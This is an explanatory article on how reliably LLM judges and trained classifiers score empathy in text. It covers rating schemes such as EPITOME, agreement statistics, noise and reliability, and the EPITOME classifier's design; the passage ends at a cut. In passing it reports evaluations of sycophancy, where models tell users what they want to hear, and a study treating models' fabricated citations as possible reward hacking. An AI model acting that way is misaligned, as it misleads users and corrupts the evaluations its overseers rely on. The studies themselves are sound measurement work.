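# Reliability of language-model judges and trained classifiers for scoring subjective qualities such as empathy

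## What it means to score empathy in text

Empathy scoring means giving a piece of writing a number for how much empathy it conveys. Psychologists have had empathy scales since at least the 1960s, but they designed them for face-to-face conversations, mostly in therapy. The conversations that researchers now want to score are often typed, and often one participant is a machine. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Almost half of those in severe psychological distress had done so. No panel of raters could read that many replies, so researchers and AI companies use software for much of the scoring.

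Suppose a student posts on a support forum: "I failed my nursing exam again. I haven't told my parents and I can't sleep." Ana answers, "Oh no, I feel so sad for you. Sending you a big hug." Ben answers, "It must be lonely, hiding this from your parents. Are you scared of how they'd react?"

Suppose a student shares some news, and Ana and Ben each write a reply. Ana tells the student how she feels about the news. Ben doesn't mention his own feelings, but he notices something the student only hinted at and asks about it. Which reply is more empathic depends on whether the word means expressing an emotional response or understanding the other person.

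Empathy is a *construct*, a quality that nobody can observe directly, so researchers must define it before they can score it. Psychologists usually divide it into two parts, or *facets*, which a rater can score separately. The affective facet is the emotional response to another person's trouble, which shows up in text as warmth, compassion or concern. The cognitive facet is working out what the other person is going through and letting them know you understand. Ana's reply is nearly all affective, and Ben's is nearly all cognitive. Ana's hug would add very little to her score on the scale that the psychologists Charles Truax and Robert Carkhuff published in 1967, which covered only the communication of understanding.

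### Feeling empathy and expressing it

Studies also differ in where they locate empathy. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, found that computer scientists variously treat it as a trait (a lasting disposition), a state (what someone feels at a given moment) or a social function in conversation. In one widely used dataset, people read upsetting news articles, wrote short reactions and rated their own feelings on a questionnaire, so each text's score describes the writer's inner state. In most work on support conversations, someone else reads the reply and rates its words.

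A person can write a caring message without feeling empathy. People who do feel empathy also often fail to express it in writing, a pattern that Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) call the silent empathy effect in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*.

An instrument that reads only the text can score only what the text conveys. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) therefore study *empathic communication* rather than empathy as a trait. They define it as acknowledging and responding sensitively to someone's emotions, experiences and perspectives with the aim of making them feel understood. That definition applies to a chatbot's reply as easily as to a person's, and it leaves open whether the chatbot feels anything. So when chatbot replies outscore human ones, as they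 have in several studies, the scores reflect how the replies are worded.

Definitions of empathy also matter when a model trained on one task is reused for another. Lahnala and colleagues took 18 empathy-related prediction tasks from nine datasets, trained a model on one task and then checked whether this helped or hurt when they retrained it on another. How finely a dataset's creators had defined empathy, and how closely their labels followed that definition, predicted the outcome better than the amount of data or the similarity of the texts did. Even when two datasets both have "empathy" labels, training on one can do little to improve predictions on the other.

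### The EPITOME scheme

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPITOME, the scheme that comes up most often in this field. The team built it with clinical psychologists by adapting older therapy scales to short typed exchanges. EPITOME divides empathic communication into three mechanisms. A rater reads the seeker's post and the reply together and scores each mechanism 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). The examples below are all replies to someone who wrote that they were about to have an anxiety attack.

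| Mechanism | The question | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions (affective) | Does the reply express or hint at warmth, compassion or concern? | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations (cognitive) | Does it convey an understanding of what the seeker feels and is going through? | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
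| Explorations (cognitive) | Does it try to find out more about those feelings and experiences? | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

The difference between a 1 and a 2 is how explicit the reply is. "Everything will be fine" scores a 1 because it implies concern without naming it, and "I understand how you feel" scores a 1 because it claims understanding without showing any. A tactful reply that leaves the feeling unnamed can therefore score a 1, however comforting it is.

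Under these rules, Ana gets 2 for emotional reactions and 0 for the other mechanisms. Ben gets 2 for interpretations, because he names a feeling the student never mentioned, and 2 for explorations, because his question is specific. His emotional reactions score is probably 0, though a generous rater might hear concern in "It must be lonely" and give him a 1. If it is 0, Ben's total is 4 and Ana's is 2. Adding the scores treats a point for warmth as equal to a point for curiosity, which is a choice the definitions don't settle. A researcher who cared only about warmth would pick Ana from the same scores.

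Suppose Dev also replies to the student: "You can usually resit in the spring. Email the registrar this week, ask for last year's papers and do one every evening until then." This reply scores 0 on everything because Sharma and colleagues, in line with older scales, count replies that only advise or inform as showing no empathy. The student might still find it the most useful reply in the thread, but an empathy score isn't meant to measure usefulness. Chen, Hogan and Hale also argue in *Empathy Practices in Social Media Discourse* that the value of empathy in a reply depends on the context.

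Another scheme, called Perceived Empathy, has raters judge on a seven-point scale how far a reply "would make the discloser feel understood", validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. Raters therefore score the reply's likely effect on the discloser rather than its content. They are strangers predicting that effect, and nobody asks the discloser. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the empathy a reply expresses may differ from the empathy a seeker perceives, but they measured expressed empathy because collecting ratings from people in distress is difficult and ethically risky.

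Forecasts of this sort also tend to overlap. Kumar and colleagues had communication experts apply the nine Perceived Empathy questions. For eight of the nine, the answers to the other questions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in ratings, so the experts seem to have been reporting one overall impression several times.

Schemes can even contradict each other. Suppose Cleo writes to the student, "I failed mine twice, and I hid it for months because I was so ashamed." EPITOME treats describing a similar experience as a way of conveying understanding, so the sentence earns a 2 for interpretations. But Kumar and colleagues also test their own scheme, Lend an Ear, which counts shifting the focus to oneself as a fault. Cleo's sentence could count for her under EPITOME and against her under Lend an Ear, even if no rater made a mistake. Kumar and colleagues say that no universally agreed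 framework exists.

### Instruments, reliability and validity

An *instrument* is anything that turns a text into a score. It can be a panel of people, such as the eight freelancers whom Sharma and colleagues hired, trained over the phone and on practice posts, and had label about 10,000 pairs of posts and replies. A *trained classifier* is a model fitted to human-labelled examples like these so that it can assign new text to one of a fixed set of levels. Sharma and colleagues made theirs by adapting RoBERTa, an existing language model. An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, that is given the text and a question or rubric in ordinary words and returns a rating. Its prompt, scale and settings are all part of the instrument, so rewording the question may create a different instrument.

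*Reliability* is how consistently an instrument or a set of raters scores the same items. *Validity* is whether the scores measure the intended quality rather than something that accompanies it.

An instrument can be reliable without being valid. A program that scores empathy by counting words would give Ana 13, Ben 16 and Dev 24. It would produce the same scores tomorrow, as would a second copy of the program, so it is perfectly reliable. But it would rank the reply that mentions the registrar's office above the one that mentions a hug. This kind of failure is dangerous because it can stay hidden. If the more empathic replies in a collection happen to be longer, the word counts will correlate with human ratings and the program will appear to work.

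Even sophisticated judges can agree on scores without measuring empathy. For example, several judges may agree because they all score fluent sympathy as understanding. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of how the AI company Anthropic assessed one of its models, objects that the automated evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

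A score can't be valid if it isn't reliable. If the same reply gets a 0 on Monday and a 2 on Tuesday, something other than the reply changed the score. Some of the inconsistency comes from the scoring scheme, whoever applies it. Matthew Groh, who co-wrote a study with Kumar and colleagues, told Kellogg Insight in *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is." The experts in that study agreed far more on whether a reply explores the seeker's feelings, which usually takes a visible question, than on whether it conveys understanding, and language models showed much the same pattern.

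### What the score is for

How good an instrument has to be depends on what someone wants to do with the number.

The most demanding use of these scores is to estimate an *absolute level*, such as how empathic a set of replies is or how common a pattern is, because every systematic error directly affects the estimate. OpenAI publishes estimates of this kind for what it calls emotional reliance, meaning signs that a user is attached to ChatGPT at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of weekly users who show possible signs of heightened attachment at around 0.15%. When a pattern is this rare, false alarms can far outnumber real cases. If 150 of 100,000 users truly show the signs, a detector that catches all 150 but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 1,150 people,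 about 1,000 of them wrongly. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change these estimates a lot.

Scores need much the same accuracy when a system acts on a threshold. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a small classifier that scans conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and shows a banner with crisis resources when it detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm. If its scores drifted upward, the banner would appear for people writing crime novels, while downward drift would leave people in danger without it.

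A judge used to rank systems only has to get their order right. If it rates every reply half a point too warm, the order is still correct. The ranking goes wrong when a bias favours one system, such as when the judge scores long replies higher and one chatbot is wordier than the rest. Anthropic uses a judge to compare models for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. One model plays out a worrying scenario with the model under test over dozens of exchanges, another grades the transcript, and staff spot-check the grades. The company reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than an earlier model, Opus 4.1, on a chart that shows relative performance rather than absolute rates. Such tests are now a routine part of a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers conversations about self-harm and disordered eating, along with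 an automated audit that includes character traits.

The highest-ranked model isn't always the best one, either. The Decoder reported that Anthropic compared Claude models on four axes, including warmth, and found that Sonnet 4.6 tended to offer comfort without judgement, while Opus 4.7 was readier to question and criticise. Anthropic thinks warmth trades off against resistance to sycophancy, so a warmer model may be worse for a user who is losing touch with reality.

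The remaining use is to measure a *change after an intervention*, such as retraining a model or giving it new instructions. A constant bias cancels out here too, provided the instrument stays the same before and after. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, for example, compares replies to difficult conversations from before and after an October 2025 update to ChatGPT, with language models grading whether each reply complied with company policy. The share that passed on emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976. This grade measures a different construct from empathy, and a very affectionate reply could fail.

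Those figures mean that failures fell by about 95%. OpenAI estimated a fall of about 80% in live traffic, and clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. These gaps show how much the size of an improvement depends on who or what measures it, and on which material. They don't show that the automated graders were wrong, since the conversations differed and so did the clinicians' baseline. The clinicians agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time.

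It is hard to keep a scoring instrument fixed when a company keeps improving it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still includes a test of emotional reliance for users under 18, but it cautions against comparing scores directly with those in earlier cards because the policies, graders and datasets have all changed.

A measure of change also has to be fine enough to detect it. Suppose someone retrains Ana to be warmer, and she now writes, "I'm heartbroken for you, and I wish I could be there tonight." Most readers would notice the difference, but her EPITOME score for emotional reactions would still be 2.

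## How agreement between raters is calculated and what it can hide

Researchers usually test a judge or classifier by having it score replies that people have already scored, then calculating how well the two sets of scores match. They also compare two people's scores to see how consistently people apply a scheme, and two runs of one judge to see whether its scores stay the same. Several statistics measure this agreement, and the same scores can look excellent on one and very poor on another.

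### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

*Percent agreement* is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Suppose experts call 90 of 100 replies empathic, while an LLM judge calls all 100 empathic. The two agree on 90 replies, so percent agreement is 90%, even though the judge hasn't distinguished between any of the replies.

*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that the raters' label frequencies would produce by chance:

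kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two raters' rates for each label, added up across the labels. Here the experts say "empathic" 90% of the time and the judge says it 100% of the time, which gives 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9. For "unempathic" the product is 0.1 × 0 = 0. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9, the same as observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

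Another judge might also call 90 replies empathic, with the experts agreeing on 85 of them, so it catches 5 of the 10 replies the experts call unempathic. Percent agreement is again 90%, but chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

A kappa of zero can also come from the test set. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared LLM judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which people prefer one answer to the other. Its standard software always shows the preferred answer first, so the correct label is "A" for every item and every judge gets a kappa of exactly 0, however good it is. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, the kappas rose to between 0.62 and 0.90.

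The gap between the two statistics can be large even in less extreme cases. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compares LLM judges on transcripts of AI agents using software tools. The two judges that agreed most often gave the same answer on 89.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.606, which implies that they would have agreed about 73% of the time by chance. Researchers often call a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate" and anything above that "substantial". Those labels come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Landis and Koch, who offered no evidence for the cut-offs.

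A gap between agreement and kappa doesn't always mean that one label dominates. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, infers a dominant label from one study's 80% agreement and kappa of 0.59. But those figures imply chance agreement of about 51%, roughly what two evenly used labels produce. If the study had only two labels, neither can have dominated by much.

### When one label is rare

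One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each label is. Suppose a judge agrees with the experts on 90% of empathic replies and 90% of unempathic ones. On 1,000 replies split evenly, overall agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.80. If 950 of the 1,000 replies are empathic, overall agreement is still 90%, but the agreement expected by chance rises from 50% to 82%, so kappa falls to 0.43 even though the judge recognises each kind of reply as well as before.

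*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures because, in some settings, the judges nearly always answer "no" when asked whether a model refused a request. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are lopsided by design. It reports percent agreement, along with PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently from kappa.

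These alternatives avoid the drop in kappa, but useless judges can also score highly on them. The judge that calls all 100 replies empathic gets a PABAK of 0.80 and an AC1 of 0.89. With two labels, PABAK only rescales percent agreement (twice the proportion of agreement, minus one), so a judge that gets 90% of each kind of reply right also gets 0.80.

Reporting a judge's accuracy on each label separately is more informative. *Sensitivity* is the share of empathic replies that the judge labels empathic, and *specificity* is the share of unempathic replies that it labels unempathic. A judge that labels 90% of each kind correctly has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9, whatever the mix of replies. A judge that labels every reply empathic has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

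Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the two. This gives 0.90 for the useful judge and 0.50, the same as guessing, for the useless one. (F1, a popular score that ignores correctly identified negatives, would give the useless judge 0.95.) Their argument starts from what happens when a judge compares two models. If a share *x* of a model's replies is truly empathic, the judge will report this share:

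reported share = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*)

Subtracting one model's reported share from the other's leaves:

reported difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

So if one model's replies are empathic 20 percentage points more often than the other's, the judge with 0.9 on both measures will show a difference of 16 points, and the judge that labels everything empathic will show none. The formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models. If the judge is more likely to mislabel one model's replies as empathic because of their style, it can show a difference where none exists.

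The judge with the highest overall accuracy may not be the best one for comparing models. Collot and colleagues tested two judges on 1,000 examples, of which 8.3% violated a safety policy. The first judge was 90% accurate but caught only 57% of the violations, while the second was 85% accurate and caught 76%. The first would preserve 49% of a true difference in violation rates between models, and the second 61%. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best in 75% of cases, compared with 68% when choosing by plain accuracy.

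Collot and colleagues also object that kappa measures consistency between two raters, when accuracy is what matters. That objection is weaker for empathy because nobody has the true labels, only those of a panel whose members disagree, and kappa treats the panel and the judge as two fallible raters.

### Scales with more than two levels

EPITOME scores each mechanism 0, 1 or 2, and plain kappa treats a 0 against a 2 as no worse than a 0 against a 1. *Quadratically weighted kappa* counts each disagreement in proportion to its squared distance, so being two levels out costs four times as much as being one level out:

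weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose the experts give 40 replies a 0, 20 a 1 and 40 a 2, and two judges use each level as often as the experts do. Each judge disagrees with the experts on 20 replies, but one judge's errors are all one level off and the other's are all two levels off. Both have 80% agreement and a plain kappa of 0.69. Weighted kappa can instead compare the average squared distance between the judge's and experts' scores with the distance expected by chance, which here is 1.60. The observed averages are 0.20 and 0.80, so the weighted kappas are 0.88 for the judge with the smaller errors and 0.50 for the other. This weighted kappa is suitable when two raters have scored the same items on an ordered scale.

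*Krippendorff's alpha* has the same form, 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), but it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits a panel in which each person labels only part of a large collection. The researcher can count disagreement as all or nothing for categories, or as squared distance for numerical scores. Alpha pools all the raters' labels to estimate chance agreement, so it can differ slightly from kappa. For the judge that calls everything empathic, alpha is −0.05.

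For numerical scores, such as an average over several seven-point questions, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC. It depends on *variance*, the average squared distance of scores from their mean:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from error)

The ICC is close to 1 when scores vary a lot between replies but little between raters on the same reply. Its *absolute agreement* form counts a constant offset between raters as error, while its *consistency* form ignores it.

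### A judge that scores every reply a point too high

Suppose experts score five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and a judge scores them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The judge has scored every reply one point too high.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.83 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance | 0.80 |
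| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 |
| Percent agreement | 0% |

The correlation is perfect because the formula subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores. The experts' average is 3 and the judge's is 4, so both sets of scores become −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the extra point disappears. The formula then divides by each rater's spread, which removes differences in scale. A judge that scored the same five replies 4.0, 4.25, 4.5, 4.75 and 5.0 would also have a correlation of 1.

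Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the different forms of the ICC and comparing them. If consistency is higher than absolute agreement, as it is here, one rater is scoring systematically higher than the other. Many researchers don't check for this. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care, found that 18 of 29 studies with continuous scores reported a correlation and no ICC. None of the studies that reported an ICC specified which version.

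The extra point wouldn't change a ranking, but a company counting the replies that score at least 5 would now include every true 4.

### How noise shrinks correlations and differences

Statisticians usually model an imperfect score like this:

observed score = true score + noise

The *true score* is the average score the instrument would give an item over endless repetitions. It needn't reflect how empathetic the item is. For a program that counts words, the true score is the word count. *Noise* is random variation around that average. The judge's extra point isn't noise, because the judge adds it every time.

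If the noise is unrelated to the true scores, the two variances add up. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the standard definition of reliability as a ratio:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out the scores are. It is the square root of the variance, so the true SD equals the observed SD times the square root of the reliability. This is enough to work out how noise affects correlations and differences between groups.

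A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the product of their SDs. Independent noise doesn't change the covariance on average, but it makes both SDs larger. Replacing the true SDs with the observed ones gives:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Suppose a judge has a reliability of 0.9 and a single human rater has a reliability of 0.5. Even if their true scores are perfectly correlated, the correlation between their observed scores will be only √0.45, or 0.67. A researcher seeing that figure might blame the judge when most of the noise comes from the human. Averaging the scores of four such raters, if their errors are independent, raises the reliability of the human score to 0.8 and the highest possible correlation to 0.85.

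If the judge and the human raters both give extra credit for something irrelevant, such as length, their errors are not independent. The shared error raises the correlation, and no statistic computed from the scores alone can reveal it.

Differences between groups shrink too. Researchers usually express them as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages in units of the SD within the groups:

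*d* = (average of group 2 − average of group 1) / pooled SD

The pooled SD combines the spread of the two groups. If a chatbot's replies average 4.2 before retraining and 4.6 afterwards, and the SD is 0.8 both times, *d* is 0.5.

Noise cancels out of the averages when there are enough replies, so the 0.4 points on top of the fraction stay the same. But noise increases the SD on the bottom, and so:

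observed *d* = true *d* × √reliability

With a reliability of 0.49, a true *d* of 0.5 appears as 0.35, and a study needs about twice as many replies to have the same chance of detecting the difference (statistical power). Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, derived this rule and confirmed the shrinkage in simulations, partly because several published papers had said that poor reliability does no harm when researchers compare groups. The rule assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, that the instrument is equally reliable for both groups, and that each item's group is known for certain. If raters sorted the replies into "empathic" and "unempathic", their mistakes shrink the difference further.

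### Why reliability in one sample doesn't carry over to another

Because reliability is a ratio, it depends on the items being scored as well as on the instrument. Suppose a judge's noise has an SD of 0.5 points. On a mixed collection of forum replies, from cruel to very kind, the true scores might have an SD of 1 point. The reliability is then 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.80. If the same judge, with the same noise, scores replies from one polished chatbot whose true scores have an SD of only 0.25, the reliability is 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.25), or 0.20. The highest correlation the judge could reach with an equally noisy human rater would also fall from 0.80 to 0.20.

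Krajcsi makes the same point about people, noting that a test can be less reliable among university students than among everyone their age because the students are more alike. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* describes simulations in which selecting people from a narrow range led researchers to substantially underestimate the ratings' reliability.

An LLM judge's agreement with people also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 and people chose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the chatbots were close in quality, and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. A judge that agrees with people about very different chatbots may still do badly when comparing two versions of the same one.

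But low reliability doesn't always make a difference hard to detect. Suppose retraining adds 0.25 points to every reply's score. The observed *d* is about 0.22 in the mixed collection, because the replies vary widely, and about 0.45 in the narrow one, even though reliability there is only 0.20. The true *d* in the narrow collection is 1.0, so noise has still removed more than half of it.

*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) describes a version of this in laboratory tasks in psychology, such as the Stroop task, where people take longer to name a word's ink colour when the word spells a different colour. Almost everyone shows the effect, so it's easy to find in a small group, but people differ so little in its size that the task can't reliably rank them. Krajcsi explains that reliability depends on the ratio of true variance to noise variance, whereas the power to detect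 a given raw difference depends on their sum.

A researcher comparing two chatbots therefore needs to know how noisy the judge's scores are on those chatbots' replies, preferably in points on the scale. A reliability figure calculated from a more varied set of replies doesn't measure this noise.

### Raw agreement and kappa across 21 judges

Norman and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these statistics for LLM judges. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026, using models from nine providers. Besides RewardBench, they used MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot answers or call a tie, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. They turned off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning and used a single prompt, so the same models might do better under other conditions.

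On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human choice 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. MT-Bench has three labels (A, B and tie), so they put chance agreement at about one third and say that 85% agreement then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

A kappa of 0.48 is inconsistent with 85% agreement and chance agreement of one third. Those figures give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. To get 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 71%, far more than three evenly used labels can produce.

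Ties probably explain much of the gap. When Norman and colleagues calculate the match rate, they leave out comparisons that people called a tie, but they apparently include them when they calculate kappa. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which introduced the benchmark, reported 85% agreement for GPT-4 without ties and 66% with them. With chance agreement at one third, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49, almost exactly what Norman and colleagues found. On these figures, about half of the gap comes from counting ties and the rest from correcting for chance.

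RewardBench supports this explanation because people never call a tie there. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice 95.6% of the time. Since the order of the answers is shuffled, chance agreement should be about 50%. That would make kappa 0.91, close to the reported 0.90. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, though Norman and colleagues write that balance raises it. Two raters agree by chance 50% of the time if both split two labels evenly, and 82% of the time if both split them 90 to 10.

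Norman and colleagues are right that a match rate alone makes a judge look better than it is. But a reader who sees "85% agreement" should ask how ties were handled before asking how much of the agreement is due to chance. Ties could be a large share of empathy data, because two replies may well be equally warm.

The rankings also changed from one benchmark to another. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. This is partly because the MT-Bench kappas are so close together that tiny differences change the order. But the benchmarks also measure different things, and a judge that predicts which answer people prefer may be poor at recognising which one is correct. There's little reason to assume that either skill carries over to scoring empathy.

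### Judges that repeat the same mistake

Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges several times on the same items to measure *test-retest reliability*, which is how consistent a judge's results are across runs. They then swapped the order of the two answers to measure *position bias*, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second.

Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest test-retest reliability on MT-Bench, at 0.992. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. Answers in one position won about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased judge. Swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench items and 37% of JudgeBench items. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test-retest reliability of 0.988, and answers in one position won about 62% of the time.

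In the error model, these judges have very little noise, and their preference for a position is part of the "true score". Repeating the test shows whether a judge is noisy but can't reveal this bias, which can be detected by swapping the answers. Stable judges aren't generally worse, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a test-retest reliability of 0.977 and only a slight position bias.

### An accurate judge that might have been guessing

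A judge can also pass an agreement test that a useless judge would nearly have passed. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examines how often language models invent their sources. Naboulsi searched databases for each citation, then had an LLM judge with web access review those that the searches hadn't confirmed. The pre-registered plan, made public before the data existed, required the judge to reach at least 90% agreement with labels that Naboulsi had assigned by hand.

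The judge and the searches together classified 96% of 50 citations correctly. But 44 of those citations were real, so a judge that always answered "real" would have scored 88%. Naboulsi compared the system with this baseline using McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. There were four of these, all in the system's favour. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this lopsided would occur 12.5% of the time, so the test couldn't rule out that the system was no better than always saying "real". This was almost inevitable with only six citations that weren't real, because even a flawless judge would have led by just six to nil, which happens by chance about 3% of the time. Kappa would have had the same problem, since it too would have depended on those six citations.

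Naboulsi then labelled 150 more citations, chosen to include many more fabrications. The judge's accuracy was 72%, against 55% for always answering "real". It was right on 57 citations where "real" was wrong, and wrong on 21 where "real" was right, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. It caught 78% of the fabrications. Although this accuracy is lower than the earlier figure, it is much better evidence that the judge works. The drop doesn't mean that the judge got worse, because the citations came from different models and the sample was deliberately harder. Naboulsi was the only person labelling, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

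The judge also changed during the study. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated, 49% of the next 7,500 and 50% of the rest, although the mix of material had barely changed. Naboulsi had it rejudge 250 citations from each of the first two groups, using the same prompts. After weighting, it changed its verdict on about 17% of the first group and 16% of the second, so it looked equally consistent on both. But in the first group, 29 verdicts moved from "unverifiable" to "fabricated" and only 3 moved the other way. In the second group, those numbers were 14 and 8, and another 14 verdicts moved from "unverifiable" to "real". The number of citations labeled fabricated rose from 83 to 111 in the first group, but only from 112 to 117 in the second.

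## How trained classifiers score empathy

A trained classifier's parameters stay fixed after training, so it will give the same reply the same score next year and can't drift the way Naboulsi's judge did. But everything it has learned about empathy comes from one set of texts and the people who labelled them. The best-known example is Sharma and colleagues' EPITOME classifier, which researchers still use to grade chatbots.

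### From a post and a reply to a score

The labelled data consisted of 10,143 exchanges, of which 7,062 came from the peer-support network TalkLife and 3,081 from mental-health forums on Reddit. Labellers gave each reply a level for each of the three mechanisms and highlighted the words that justified each level. The average kappa between pairs of labellers was 0.69.

Sharma and colleagues trained three separate models with the same design, one for each mechanism. (A common alternative is a single model with a separate output layer, or *head*, for each facet.) Each model scores an exchange in three steps.

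1. Two copies of RoBERTa, called *encoders*, convert the text into numbers. One takes the seeker's post and the other takes the reply. Each splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token a vector of 768 numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The team had first trained the encoders to fill in hidden words in millions of TalkLife posts and replies, so that they would suit the way people write there.
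2. An *attention* layer brings the post into the reply. It compares each token in the reply with every token in the post and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1. It then adds the weighted average of the post's vectors to the reply token's own vector. In Ben's reply, "hiding" might draw mostly on the student's "haven't told my parents".
3. A final layer takes the vector of a marker at the start of the reply, which serves as a summary of the whole, and produces probabilities for levels 0, 1 and 2. Another layer predicts which words a labeller would have highlighted.

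In symbols, if *r* is a reply token's vector and *s*ⱼ are the post's vectors, the second step is:

new *r* = *r* + Σ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ is proportional to exp(*r* · *s*ⱼ / √768)

Training adjusts the parameters to make the level the labellers chose more probable. Matching the highlighted words counts half as much in training as matching the level.

The usual output is the most probable level, but a researcher can also use the probabilities to calculate an *expected level*:

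expected level = 0 × *p*₀ + 1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂

If the classifier gives Ben's reply probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 for levels 0, 1 and 2 of emotional reactions, the most probable level is 0 and the expected level is 0.40 + 2 × 0.05, or 0.50. If Ben makes the reply a little warmer and the probabilities become 0.48, 0.44 and 0.08, the most probable level is still 0, but the expected level rises to 0.60.

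So the expected level can reflect changes that don't alter the label. But it treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 1 to 2, and a reply with an uncertain classification can get the same score as one classified as mildly warm. Neural networks also tend to be overconfident, which pushes expected levels towards whole numbers.

### How well it did in 2020

Sharma and colleagues trained on 75% of the exchanges, tuned on 5% and tested on the remaining 20%. They reported accuracy and *macro-F1*. The F1 score for a level combines precision, the share of replies assigned to that level that belong there, with recall, the share of replies belonging to that level that were assigned to it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one.

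| Mechanism | Source | Accuracy | Accuracy of always choosing the commonest level | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | TalkLife | 79.9% | 52.3% | 0.74 |
| Emotional reactions | Reddit | 79.4% | 67.0% | 0.74 |
| Interpretations | TalkLife | 87.5% | 79.3% | 0.67 |
| Interpretations | Reddit | 84.0% | 48.8% | 0.63 |
| Explorations | TalkLife | 86.9% | 73.4% | 0.73 |
| Explorations | Reddit | 92.6% | 85.6% | 0.73 |

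This was a good result for 2020. An ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa was 1.7 points less accurate on average, and its macro-F1 was 4 points lower. The highest accuracy in the table is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "no exploration" would have scored 85.6%.

The classifier sometimes missed a brief "Sorry to hear that!" in a reply that was mostly instructions, and it wrongly scored some replies like "You are not alone" as strong interpretations. It also confused offers such as "Do you want to talk?" with questions about the seeker's feelings.

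### Levels that are too rare to learn

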